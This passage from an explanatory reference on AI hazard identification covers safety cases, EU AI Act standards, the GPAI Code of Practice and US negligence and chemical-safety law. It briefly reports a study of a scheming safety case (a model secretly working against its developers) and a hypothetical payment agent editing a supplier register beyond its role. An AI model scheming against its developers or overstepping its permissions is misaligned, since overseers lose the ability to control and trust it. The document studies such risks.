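The Nimrod safety case is often used as an example of paperwork replacing safety, but it is better evidence against trusting unchecked claims of conformance than against following a standard. The project team had broken its own safety management plan and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser, and QinetiQ's sign-off breached the relevant regulations and standards. A competent audit of conformance could have found these failures, and counting the open hazards would have taken minutes.

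An audit would have had more trouble detecting that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A team that believes this can complete every form correctly without looking hard for evidence that the aircraft is unsafe.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in 2017 still called them invaluable. The review recommended making them shorter, giving operators and maintenance staff a major part in writing them, and calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. McDermid and Kelly's advice on wording, which the review endorsed, is easier to adopt. They recommend arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and stating where more work is needed.

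### Making the decision-maker's understanding explicit

The managers who accepted the Nimrod safety case had not read the reports carefully. AI makes this failure easier to repeat, because a language model can write a polished safety case that nobody at the company understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves a release write a statement of what they do and don't understand.

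For each part of the case, these decision-makers state whether they could explain and defend it themselves. If they are relying on someone else's understanding, they have to explain why that is reasonable. They also keep a register of things they don't fully understand and record whether the decision depends on each one. For example, a manager who doesn't know how a test works may need to know only its result. If the decision depends on something the manager doesn't understand, the manager has to learn it, justify relying on someone else or decline to approve the release.

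Stating conformance in a safety case would help a buyer who relies on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the buyer would have to write down why the auditor's judgment is a good guide to the payment agent's hazards.

Barrett and colleagues also devised tests of understanding, such as defending the safety case without help from an AI or finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. They haven't tried these tests on anyone, so nobody knows how well they would identify a manager who had only skimmed the case.

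They tried the rest of the method over 12 weeks, with a team of four playing the staff of an imaginary robot manufacturer that wanted Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write its software. The team began with a real safety case, in which Google DeepMind argued that the model wasn't capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly working against its developers). The argument relied on test results indicating that the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. A separate review in 2026 had found that these results gave "only weak confirmation" of the claims. For example, the tests were deliberately less realistic than real use, and the comparison with humans was reversed on two of the five stealth tasks.

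The Google case was also hard for a customer to reuse. It relied on Google's oversight of the model, which a customer doesn't get with the product. It covered "severe" harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while the robot company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. A firm that builds a payment agent on a licensed model would have the same problem with its supplier's safety case.

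The team listed 18 doubts about its own argument. One was about the claim that the company had identified all the remaining risks. Developers cite conformance to support this kind of claim. The team objected that working with the agent might change employees' behaviour in ways nobody could foresee. It rated this doubt as serious and noted that more evidence or better arguments couldn't remove it.

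The team found further gaps by comparing its case with government guidance on human insiders, the employees who steal from or sabotage their employers. The team had not considered that the agent might influence staff or help an outsider get into the company's systems. Any developer can make this kind of comparison with little effort, and it gives direct evidence about how complete the hazard list is.

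The team concluded that it couldn't justify using the coding agent as first planned, so it changed the question to whether the company should pay for more controls and evidence. Similarly, a developer whose evidence doesn't support a claim about its hazards can make a narrower claim that the evidence does support.

### A worked argument for the payment agent

Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI safety cases because it puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A developer who puts a certificate directly under the claim "all hazards identified" omits the same kind of argument.

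The payment company could avoid this by stating each claim separately and listing the doubts about it. Its top claim might be, "The risks from version 3 of the payment agent are controlled well enough for it to pay our invoices of up to £5,000 until 30 June." The evidence below is invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubts |
|---|---|---|
| The controls work against every listed hazard | Tests of each control on version 3, in which the agent could no longer edit the supplier register | An administrator could restore that permission by mistake |
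| The list includes every significant hazard | A second team found two missing hazards, neither serious. In 3,000 test invoices, two kinds of failure occurred exactly once. The list matched seven of ten recent incidents elsewhere. | Both teams used the same diagram. Fraudsters will change their methods. Three incidents had no match. |
| The team carried out the search properly | HAZOP worksheets for all 220 combinations, and an audit against a company procedure based on IEC 61882 | No fraud specialist attended the last two sessions. Nobody studied manual reruns of failed payments. |
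| A hazard missing from the list would do limited damage | The bank blocks the agent's payments once they reach £20,000 in a day | Staff check the bank statements only once a month |

Conformance is evidence only for the claim about how the team searched for hazards. If that claim turned out to be false, the company would have to reconsider the other claims, since a team that worked from the wrong diagram might have tested the wrong controls.

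The evidence that the hazard list is complete is decent, but new kinds of failure could still appear. Two kinds of failure each appeared only once in 3,000 invoices, so the Good–Turing method estimates that about 0.07% of invoices will produce a new kind. At 5,000 invoices a week, that is about three invoices. Most of the new failures may be trivial, but the company can't honestly claim to have found every hazard. It should also define "significant", for example as any hazard that could cost more than £5,000 or leave a supplier unpaid for a month.

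The limit on damage is therefore important, and more frequent checks would be an easy way to strengthen it. With a monthly check, the company could lose £20,000 to an unforeseen fraud on each of 22 working days, or £440,000 in total, before anyone noticed. A weekly check would reduce that to £100,000. The daily limit wouldn't help an honest supplier whose invoices the agent kept rejecting, so the company would need another safeguard for that.

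For each doubt, somebody has to resolve it, narrow the claim or explicitly accept the risk. For instance, the company could ban manual reruns until the team has studied them. ONR warns that safety cases often defer such problems to an action plan with no firm dates. Habli and Kelly caution that a diagram of an argument can create an illusion of truth. A tidy table can do the same, so readers still have to check whether the evidence in each row is sound.

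### Overstated and corrected wordings

Most readers will see only a sentence or two about hazard identification, so developers should word those sentences carefully. The corrected versions below use more invented details.

| Overstated | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "All hazards were identified in accordance with IEC 61882." | "Six people carried out a HAZOP of version 3, following IEC 61882 (2016), and recorded 34 hazards. They did not study manual reruns. A second team found two more hazards, neither serious. Others may remain." |
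| "Our hazards were identified in accordance with ISO/IEC 23894." | "We use ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance on managing AI risk. We looked for this product's hazards in three workshops with engineers and accounts staff, and customers can read the resulting list." |
| "Our agent is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, so its risks are under control." | "An accredited certifier has certified our management system for developing and supporting the agent. The auditors did not assess whether our list of hazards is complete." |

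Whatever their legal effect, the corrected versions give a reader, such as a buyer, enough detail to ask whether version 3 is still in use, why nobody studied the reruns, and what the second team found.

These conformance statements are also longer, and Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases were already far too long, partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices. But the extra sentences belong in the summary, where a busy manager will read them, and the 220 worksheet entries can go in an appendix.

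ONR expects a nuclear site's safety case to explain potential weaknesses openly, for example in the summary. An AI developer may worry that admitting gaps will send customers to a competitor that claims to have found every hazard. Buyers can encourage openness by asking every supplier which version of its system it studied, what it left out and what a second team found. A supplier that claims to have found every hazard would then have to answer the same questions as one that admits gaps.

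## How European Union law treats conformance

European Union (EU) law gives some claims of conformance a fixed effect, whereas in the cases so far readers could decide how much weight to give such a claim. If a developer follows a standard that the European Commission has officially cited, the authorities must presume that the developer's AI system meets the matching legal requirement until someone shows otherwise. By December 2026 the Commission had cited a standard for AI quality management, but the standard for finding hazards was still a draft.

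The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns high-risk systems, which could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring as an example, so a recruitment tool that ranks applicants would count as high-risk. The payment agent probably wouldn't, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its developer could follow all the new European standards and gain no legal benefit under these rules. The same firm's credit tool might be high-risk if it rates individuals, such as self-employed suppliers.

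### How a standard gains legal force

The European Commission describes most of this process in its guidance on AI standards.

1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that names the legal requirements to cover. It adopted its first request for the AI Act in May 2023, before the Act became law.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, writes the draft. Its experts apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't do any drafting.
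3. The national bodies collect comments and vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the final text.
4. The Commission assesses whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal of the European Union. CEN-CENELEC (2021) explains that a standard is formally "harmonised" if a standards body developed it under a Commission request, whether or not the Commission has cited it. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it follows a harmonised standard that has no legal effect yet. The Commission can also withdraw a citation, so an assessor should check that the citation is still in force.

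A citation may cover only part of a standard. An annex to each harmonised standard, usually called Annex ZA, matches its clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to cover. The Commission can also add restrictions, as it did for EN 18031, a standard on the cybersecurity of radio equipment. That standard allows a manufacturer to let users go without a password. According to guidance from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, a manufacturer that uses this option doesn't get the presumption of conformity, because the product would not address the risk of unauthorised access. The manufacturer would still have to prove that its product is secure, even though it had conformed to the standard.

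### Who has to prove what

Suppose the Commission has cited a risk management standard. If the recruitment tool's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) can show that it followed the standard, the burden shifts to the authorities to prove that the tool breaches the law anyway.

| What the provider followed | What the provider has to show | What an authority has to show |
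|---|---|---|
| A cited standard, in full | That it met the standard's requirements | That the system breaches the law despite this |
| Some clauses of a cited standard | The same for those clauses, and its own evidence for the rest | The same for those clauses, and that the other evidence falls short |
| An uncited standard, or none | That its own method meets the law | That this evidence falls short |

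The shift matters more for hazard identification than for many other requirements. An inspector can measure a dangerous voltage on a toaster's casing, but to prove that a hazard is missing from a list, the inspector has to think of the hazard first or wait until it harms someone.

A product may go on sale before any outsider has read the provider's list of hazards. For most uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, providers may carry out the conformity assessment themselves. For certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, a provider may do this only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment body.

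An authority can still defeat the presumption by finding that the provider skipped part of the standard, or that Annex ZA doesn't list the legal requirement in dispute. It could also test the product, for example by sending the recruitment tool 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the tool consistently ranked the women lower, perfect worksheets would do little to defend the provider. Member states and the European Parliament can also formally object to the standard itself, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation.

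Article 82 of the Act allows national authorities to require a provider to take measures if its system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The drafters evidently didn't think compliance would remove every serious risk.

The presumption is a rule about who has to argue a case, not an estimate of coverage. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 845 of 1,000 hazard analyses conformed to a standard, but 560 of those had inadequate coverage. If the Commission had cited that standard, all 845 would have received the presumption. There is a reasonable case for such a rule, because regulators can't repeat every provider's analysis and companies need to know what is expected of them. But buyers don't have to rely on the presumption and can still ask to see the list.

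### Whether Article 9 requires coverage or diligence

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must use it to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the product as intended, and to evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

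If this were only a duty of diligence, a provider could meet it by searching carefully, even if its list omitted a foreseeable risk. Under a duty of coverage, that omission would be a breach. The two readings lead to the same result in most cases.

| The risk | A competent provider could have foreseen it | Nobody could reasonably have foreseen it |
|---|---|---|
| Is on the list | Duty met | More than the law asks for |
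| Is missing after a careless search | Breach | No breach for this risk, though the poor process may be one |
| Is missing after a careful search | Breach only if the duty is one of coverage | No breach |

Six qualified people could hold three workshops on the recruitment tool and list bias by sex, age and ethnic origin, yet not realise that the tool marks down applicants with a gap in employment. Parents returning from leave would then never reach an interview. The search would have been diligent but still missed a risk that many recruiters could have named.

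The wording of Article 9 favours coverage, since it requires providers to identify the foreseeable risks, not merely to make reasonable efforts to find them. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, supports the same reading. It says the requirements in standards should give "strong assurance" and documented evidence that "all the relevant foreseeable risks of the AI system have been identified and addressed". A record of well-attended workshops would not come close to providing this. However, the brief is weaker evidence of what the law means than Article 9 itself, because it advises the people writing standards and gives its authors' views, which aren't necessarily the Commission's.

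The newer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, treats foreseeability similarly. It bans certain systems that can create intimate images of people without their consent. According to its recitals (the explanations at the start of an EU law), the ban covers systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lack adequate safeguards. Whether an outcome is foreseeable depends on the system and what people are likely to do with it, so a provider probably could not avoid the ban by leaving the outcome off its list.

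The provider of the recruitment tool still has a good argument that the risk may not have been reasonably foreseeable, since six competent people using a recognised method didn't think of employment gaps. An authority would answer with published research, complaints about similar tools or a competitor's hazard list. Diligence is therefore relevant again, as evidence of what a provider could have foreseen.

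Article 9 is therefore best read as a duty to identify every risk in a limited set. Suppose the recruitment tool has 20 equally serious hazards, of which a competent provider could foresee 15. A provider that lists all 15 complies, although it has covered only 75% of the 20 hazards, while one that lists 14 of the 15 is in breach, however carefully it searched. Article 9 also leaves out risks that the provider can't reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

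The set of risks that providers must identify also grows over time, because they have to consider data collected after release. A hazard that nobody could have predicted at launch becomes a known risk once users report it. No court has settled any of this, because the duty doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems.

### Why the ISO/IEC standards don't give a presumption

The Commission says it prefers to rely on international standards where they fit the law. For quality management, it decided that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit, because its goals and definitions differ from those of the system the AI Act requires. It asked for a new European standard instead. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft of that standard, Smith states that ISO/IEC 42001 isn't part of the EU harmonisation process.

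The Joint Research Centre gives broader reasons. It finds that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects people from the products. For example, a company using the recruitment tool might list a discrimination lawsuit as a threat to its own objectives and rate it as unlikely, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the tool ranked them. The harm to applicants is just as great whether or not anyone sues. The Centre also says in its brief that many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI, fall outside existing international standards.

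This criticism is slightly unfair, because ISO/IEC 42001 also covers consequences for individuals and society. But the certificate is for the organisation, so an authority would still have to find out what the company did about the recruitment tool.

According to the JRC, documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity. The JRC's brief doesn't name ISO/IEC 23894, but the point applies to it because the standard consists of guidance.

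CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 23894 in 2024, so the title of the European edition begins with "EN", like that of any other European standard. The prefix could easily mislead a buyer, because it doesn't mean that the Commission requested or cited the standard. A provider may still find the guidance useful, but would have to prove by other means that it had met Article 9.

### The cited standard and the draft

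CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The decision may contain restrictions that affect anyone relying on the standard's citation. The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is at a much earlier stage.

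| | EN 18286 | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The provider's quality management system | The management of risks from an AI system |
| Matching duty in the AI Act | Article 17 | Article 9 |
| Status | Cited in October 2026 | Draft |
| What conformance could show | The provider has procedures for meeting its legal duties | The provider searched for this system's hazards in the way described |

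In the first column, "quality" has the unusual meaning used in the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which is compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. A provider with a good quality management system in this sense has working procedures for design, testing, suppliers, changes, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. The draft has a clause on dealing with risks, and an annex explains how the standard relates to other harmonised standards, which are meant to supply the detail on subjects such as risk management.

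A provider could announce today that it follows "the harmonised standard for the AI Act" and mean only its quality management. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, but quality management is in Article 17, so lawyers may disagree about the citation's exact legal effect. Unless Annex ZA of the published standard lists Article 9, nobody should presume from the citation that the provider has found the risks of a particular product.

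The draft of prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, is much more relevant. It divides risk identification into four subclauses. The table shows how they apply to the recruitment tool.

| Subclause of the draft | Example for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| 6.2.1 Intended purpose | It ranks applicants for office jobs, and a recruiter reads every application |
| 6.2.2 Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A busy recruiter reads only the top ten |
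| 6.2.3 Characteristics related to risks | The model learned from ten years of the employer's own decisions |
| 6.2.4 Hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations | It marks down gaps in employment, and a parent returning from leave applies |

A team that worked through these in order would have a fair chance of finding the problem with employment gaps. The definition of misuse also helps, because it includes interaction with other AI systems. Someone might then ask what happens when applicants use a chatbot to write their CVs and the tool favors the chatbot's style.

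The draft's clauses on staff competence, testing and information collected after release could also support the search, as could its optional annex with examples of hazards. According to the draft, other standards or regulations can require specific methods for particular systems.

The draft's process "intends to assist" providers in identifying hazards. That stated purpose, at least, falls short of the Joint Research Centre's "strong assurance". In the title of clause 9.4, "Completeness of risk control", completeness refers to the controls. The clause with the same title in ISO 14971, the medical device standard from which the draft takes some of its definitions, covers only hazardous situations the manufacturer has already identified. If the final text follows that model, a provider could pass the completeness check even if its list of hazards omitted employment gaps.

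An assessor could judge how much the finished standard adds by checking whether it requires work that produces evidence about the list of risks itself, such as a search by a second team. Without such a requirement, citing the standard in the Official Journal would give providers the legal benefit of the presumption of conformity, but buyers would learn little more about coverage than they would from a good HAZOP report.

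The provider also decides how much risk is acceptable, because the draft requires objective criteria but doesn't set acceptable levels. The earlier concern about companies choosing their own tolerance for harm applies here too, so an assessor should read the criteria before the ratings.

### Delays to the standards and the law

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft out for comment on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the February 2025 due date in its catalogue entry. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments until 9 July. DIN (2026), its German counterpart, took comments on the German and English version until 11 November. The committee still has to deal with the comments, and the catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

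In Regulation 2026/1744, published on 24 July 2026, the EU said it was delaying the law partly because standards and national arrangements for assessing conformity had arrived late, making compliance harder than expected. Mills (2026) reports the new dates in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

| Systems | New date for the high-risk rules |
|---|---|
| Those on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), such as recruitment tools | 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned |
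| Those in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as some medical devices | August 2028 |

According to Mills, the risk management duties for the listed uses are unchanged. A recruitment tool's provider will have to do the same work but will have more time.

The extra time may not be enough for the standard. The Commission took 94 days to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If prEN 18228 appears on 30 March 2027 and its citation takes equally long, it would be cited at the start of July, five months before the duties begin. Another delay like the last one would push the citation well into 2028, and providers would have to show compliance with Article 9 without the presumption.

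The new regulation also affects which systems need such an analysis. A component can make a product high-risk if it has a safety function, and the recitals now explain that this depends on the provider's intended purpose for the component. A system intended solely for convenience or better performance has no safety function. The recitals also call for further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws at the same time. These could save a manufacturer from writing two overlapping hazard analyses.

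An assessor may soon see "Not high-risk" instead of a claim of conformance. This phrase describes the system's legal status. The system may have just as many hazards as before, and its provider may have had less reason to look for them.

### Standards and fundamental rights

Some critics doubt that technical committees should decide how to deal with risks to fundamental rights. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this problem in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They expected standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights, to do much of the real rule-making.

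The recruitment tool shows why this is difficult. An engineer can set a temperature limit for a battery and test whether the battery stays below it. The tool's provider might similarly treat the risk as acceptable if the share of women who reach an interview is at least 80% of the share of men. But EU discrimination law sets no such safe percentage. Even if the figure were 85%, a woman whom the tool rejected could bring a case, and the court would ask whether the employer had a good justification for using the tool. The provider could have met its own criteria and still have been wrong about what the law allows.

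Two draft standards have annexes meant to address this. The annex in prEN 18228 is on fundamental rights, and covers differences in legal protection and how to set criteria for interference with a right. The annex in the draft of EN 18286 is on consulting interested parties, which could improve coverage directly. An association of working parents, for example, would probably have mentioned employment gaps. But both annexes are informative, meaning they set no requirements, and there is no general agreement on how much interference with a right is acceptable.

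Outsiders also have difficulty seeing how the committees reach their decisions. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more open. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions but can't give them orders. More openness would help assessors and anyone else relying on a standard find out, for example, whether a committee had considered requiring a second team's search but dropped the idea because of its cost.

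The texts can be hard to get. DIN sells its edition of the draft from €173.40. In 2024, in a case mainly about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. Someone who has lost a job opportunity because of software has good reason to want to read the rules its provider followed.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

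The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems with particular uses. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and stricter ones for the most capable models, which may pose "systemic" risks. These risks have large-scale effects, for example on public health or security. No harmonised standard covers these duties yet. Providers can instead use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission has endorsed.

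The Code, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign its safety chapter to identify systemic risks in two ways. They must always consider four specified risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Companies must also look for other risks through a structured process. They list risks that could arise from the model, drawing on what they know about it and similar models, including past incidents. They then decide which risks are systemic and write scenarios for how each of these could lead to harm.

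The four specified risks guarantee minimum coverage, which none of the ISO/IEC standards does. A company that left cyberattacks off its list would clearly break its commitment. Beyond those four, the company decides what else to list, so this open part of the search is more like the other processes in this reference. The open part still requires more than developers had promised in the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

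Even for a specified risk, a company can miss how the harm comes about. "Loss of control" is too vague to suggest a safeguard, so an assessor would learn more from the detailed scenarios than from the list of headings.

The Act allows providers to rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but signing the Code doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes that presumption as an advantage of harmonised standards over codes. A company that doesn't sign has to use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. The Commission can also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A signature is a promise about future work, so an assessor needs the documents that the company produces under the Code, above all its safety framework and its report on the model in question.

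The assessor can also ask who was responsible for the search for risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part of the Code that covers responsibility for risk. Providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The assessor can ask the owner of a listed risk, such as cyberattacks, to explain it. No one owns a risk that isn't on the list, so at least one of these people should have the job of looking for missing risks.

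In August 2026, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that enforcement of the rules for AI models had started. By 14 October, according to Euronews, incidents at AI companies were testing the rules for the first time. Because the Code carries no presumption of conformity, the Commission can question whether a signatory identified the right risks without first rebutting a claim that it had complied.

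## How US and British regulators and courts treat conformance

The United States and Britain have no general rule for AI systems like the EU's presumption of conformity. The legal benefit of following a standard depends on which law applies, and ranges from almost nothing to freedom from liability. The table starts with the laws under which conformance helps a developer least.

| Law | What conformance gains | What the authority examines |
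|---|---|---|
| State laws on frontier AI | No protection, though developers must publish how they manage risk | Mostly the process |
| US rule on hazardous chemicals | It meets one part of a wider duty | The process and the hazards found |
| Negligence | Evidence of reasonable care | The process, and whether the defendant should have foreseen the hazard |
| US rules on medical devices | Fewer documents to submit | The process and the device's performance |
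| British workplace safety law | Usually enough for familiar risks | The controls, and whether they fit the hazards |
| Texas's AI law | Possibly freedom from liability | The process, and perhaps whether it uncovered the violation |

### Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build the most capable models and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not require any particular standard. A developer could meet this requirement by writing that it uses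 ISO/IEC 42001 only for its commercial products.

The developer must then comply with its own framework, so a voluntary method can become binding. If the developer writes that it will carry out an STPA before every release, it breaks the law when it skips one. This gives its lawyers a reason to promise less, using wording such as "We consider recognised methods where appropriate", because a breach would be hard to prove.

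SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that writes "we have identified all catastrophic risks in accordance with ISO/IEC 23894" therefore misleads its customers and takes a legal risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Those audits will show more about coverage if their scope includes testing a developer's hazard list against recent incidents elsewhere, as well as checking that the developer followed its framework.

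### The US rule on hazardous chemicals

The hazard analysis that OSHA requires of chemical plants "shall identify, evaluate, and control the hazards involved in the process", according to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. Unlike the EU's Article 9, this wording does not limit the duty to known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Read literally, it requires the analysis to cover every hazard, and no plant operator could ever be sure of having done that.

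Employers can use what-if questions, a checklist, a combination of the two, HAZOP, failure mode and effects analysis, fault tree analysis, or an equivalent method. The method has to suit the process, so a checklist might be enough for a simple storage tank but not for a complicated reactor.

A team that completes a good HAZOP still has more to do under the rule. Whatever method it uses, it must address:

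- earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic
- what happens if the controls fail
- where buildings and equipment stand in relation to the danger
- human factors, such as valves that workers can't easily reach

The team must include someone who knows the particular process and someone who knows the analysis method. Before the analysis starts, the employer must compile information on the chemicals, the equipment and the safe operating limits. Afterwards, the employer must resolve the team's recommendations promptly, have a qualified team update the analysis every five years, and keep every version for the life of the process. Employees and their representatives have a right to read the analyses, so people who work beside the equipment have a chance to notice what is missing.

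Employers also have to consider the effect on safety before they change the process, unless the change is a "replacement in kind", meaning the new part meets the design specification. This exemption works well for a pump, but an AI developer that copied it would have trouble, because a language model's specification may be so loose ("reads invoices and replies to suppliers") that almost any new model would meet it.

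### What OSHA's inspectors have cited

OSHA's inspectors check more than whether an analysis exists. The agency's *Attachment B Citation Summaries* paraphrases the citations it had proposed by June 2008 in a programme of refinery inspections. The citations were allegations that the companies could contest, but they show what OSHA thinks it can demand.

| Alleged fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The team didn't apply the method everywhere | A refinery left a flare system and some blowdown drums, which receive material released in an emergency, out of its HAZOP or equivalent study |
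| The team missed a hazard | Analyses in 1997, 2002 and 2007 didn't address a rack of pipes above the control room |
| The team left out a past incident | A renewed analysis didn't mention a near miss in 2001 |
| The team used old information | A 2006 renewal relied on relief system data from 1990, when the unit ran at a lower rate |
| The company dismissed a listed hazard | An analysis recorded that poor training could lead to "fire, explosion and death", but the company rated the risk as low and did nothing |

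The refinery had repeated its analysis every five years, as the rule requires, and each version had the same gap concerning the pipes above the control room. A team that renews an analysis usually starts from the old one, so it can easily repeat its omissions.

These citations also show that an authority can prove a hazard is missing from a list, at least when the hazard is familiar and visible. An inspector could see the pipe rack by looking up from outside the control room. But the payment agent's tendency to repair the supplier register shows up only when somebody tests the agent or reads its logs, so an inspector would not see it just by visiting the developer.

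### The Formosa Plastics citation

After a 2004 explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illinois, OSHA cited the company for leaving out key guide words. The explosion shows how faults can combine. According to CSB (2007), an operator who was supposed to be cleaning one reactor went to another that was still running. The operator used an emergency air hose to bypass the safety interlock meant to keep the bottom valve shut, then opened the valve. Flammable vinyl chloride poured out and exploded.

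Borden Chemical, the plant's previous owner, had analysed the hazards in 1992 and partly renewed the analysis in 1999. The 1992 team recommended that a supervisor watch every bypass and that the air hose system require a supervisor's key, but the company did neither. The 1999 team recognised that the accidental transfer of a running reactor's contents, which had already happened at least once, could cause a fire and injuries, but accepted the interlock, written procedures and training as adequate protection.

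Neither team examined the reactor cleaning procedure, where the fatal mistake began. The CSB thinks that examining it might have shown that an operator could go to the wrong reactor. The industry already had warnings from similar mistakes, which killed four people in Japan in 1961 and one in New Jersey in 1966.

Before the explosion, an audit of conformance could have caught the unfinished recommendations and the missing cleaning procedure. The 1999 judgment about the interlock was harder to fault from the documents alone, since the team had listed the hazard, its consequences and the safeguards. To challenge that judgment, a reviewer would have had to know that anyone could pick up the air hose.

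EHS Today's *Formosa Plastics Fined for Violations that Lead to Fatal Expolsion* (2004) reported that OSHA alleged 45 serious violations and three wilful ones. The alleged violations covered much more than hazard analysis, including electrical hazards and emergency training. In a settlement the following year, OSHA cut the penalty from $361,500 to $300,000 and dropped the "wilful" label, according to Claims Journal (2005). Formosa withdrew its challenge, so no judge in the case ruled on whether omitting guide words breaks the rule.

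The settlement did include a direct search for missing hazards. Formosa agreed to have people from outside each of its other PVC plants audit them for the hazards OSHA had found in Illinois. But a plant can list a hazard without controlling it. In May 2005, weeks after the settlement, an operator at Formosa's plant in Delaware City emptied the wrong reactor and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The reactor's valve had two locks with separate keys, and a colleague had given the operator the second key.

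### Negligence and *The T.J. Hooper*

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Following a recognised standard helps the defendant but doesn't decide the case. American lawyers usually trace this rule to *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision.

In March 1928 the tug T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter. The T.J. Hooper and its companion had no working receivers. Few tug owners supplied them, so the owner could argue that it had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand rejected this argument because reliable sets were cheap and would have picked up the warning. He wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

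A developer could lose the same argument about hazard identification. Suppose the company that makes the self-driving depot truck does a good HAZOP and stops there, as its competitors do. The truck then injures a worker because its drive starts ten seconds before the vision software is ready. The worker's lawyer might show that a second team could have found this gap in a week. The company could respond that nobody else in the industry pays for a second team. That would be evidence in its favour, but the court could still find it negligent.

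Hand later put the reasoning into a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose the second team costs $20,000, and there is a 2% chance that a hazard it would have found will cause a $3 million injury. The expected loss is $60,000, so the company should have paid for the search. If the chance were 0.5%, the expected loss would be only $15,000, and skipping the search would be reasonable.

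Nobody knows P for a hazard they haven't found. Comparisons like the one Caseley and colleagues made between two defence contractors could help, because they show how much one competent team can miss. A developer whose earlier second searches kept turning up serious hazards would find it hard to claim that another search wasn't worth the money.

The American Law Institute's current summary of the law, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, treats compliance with custom as evidence that the defendant wasn't negligent and departure from it as evidence that the defendant was, but neither is conclusive. A court has an advantage over an auditor because it knows which hazard caused the injury and can ask why it wasn't on the defendant's list. However, hindsight can make that hazard seem more foreseeable than it was.

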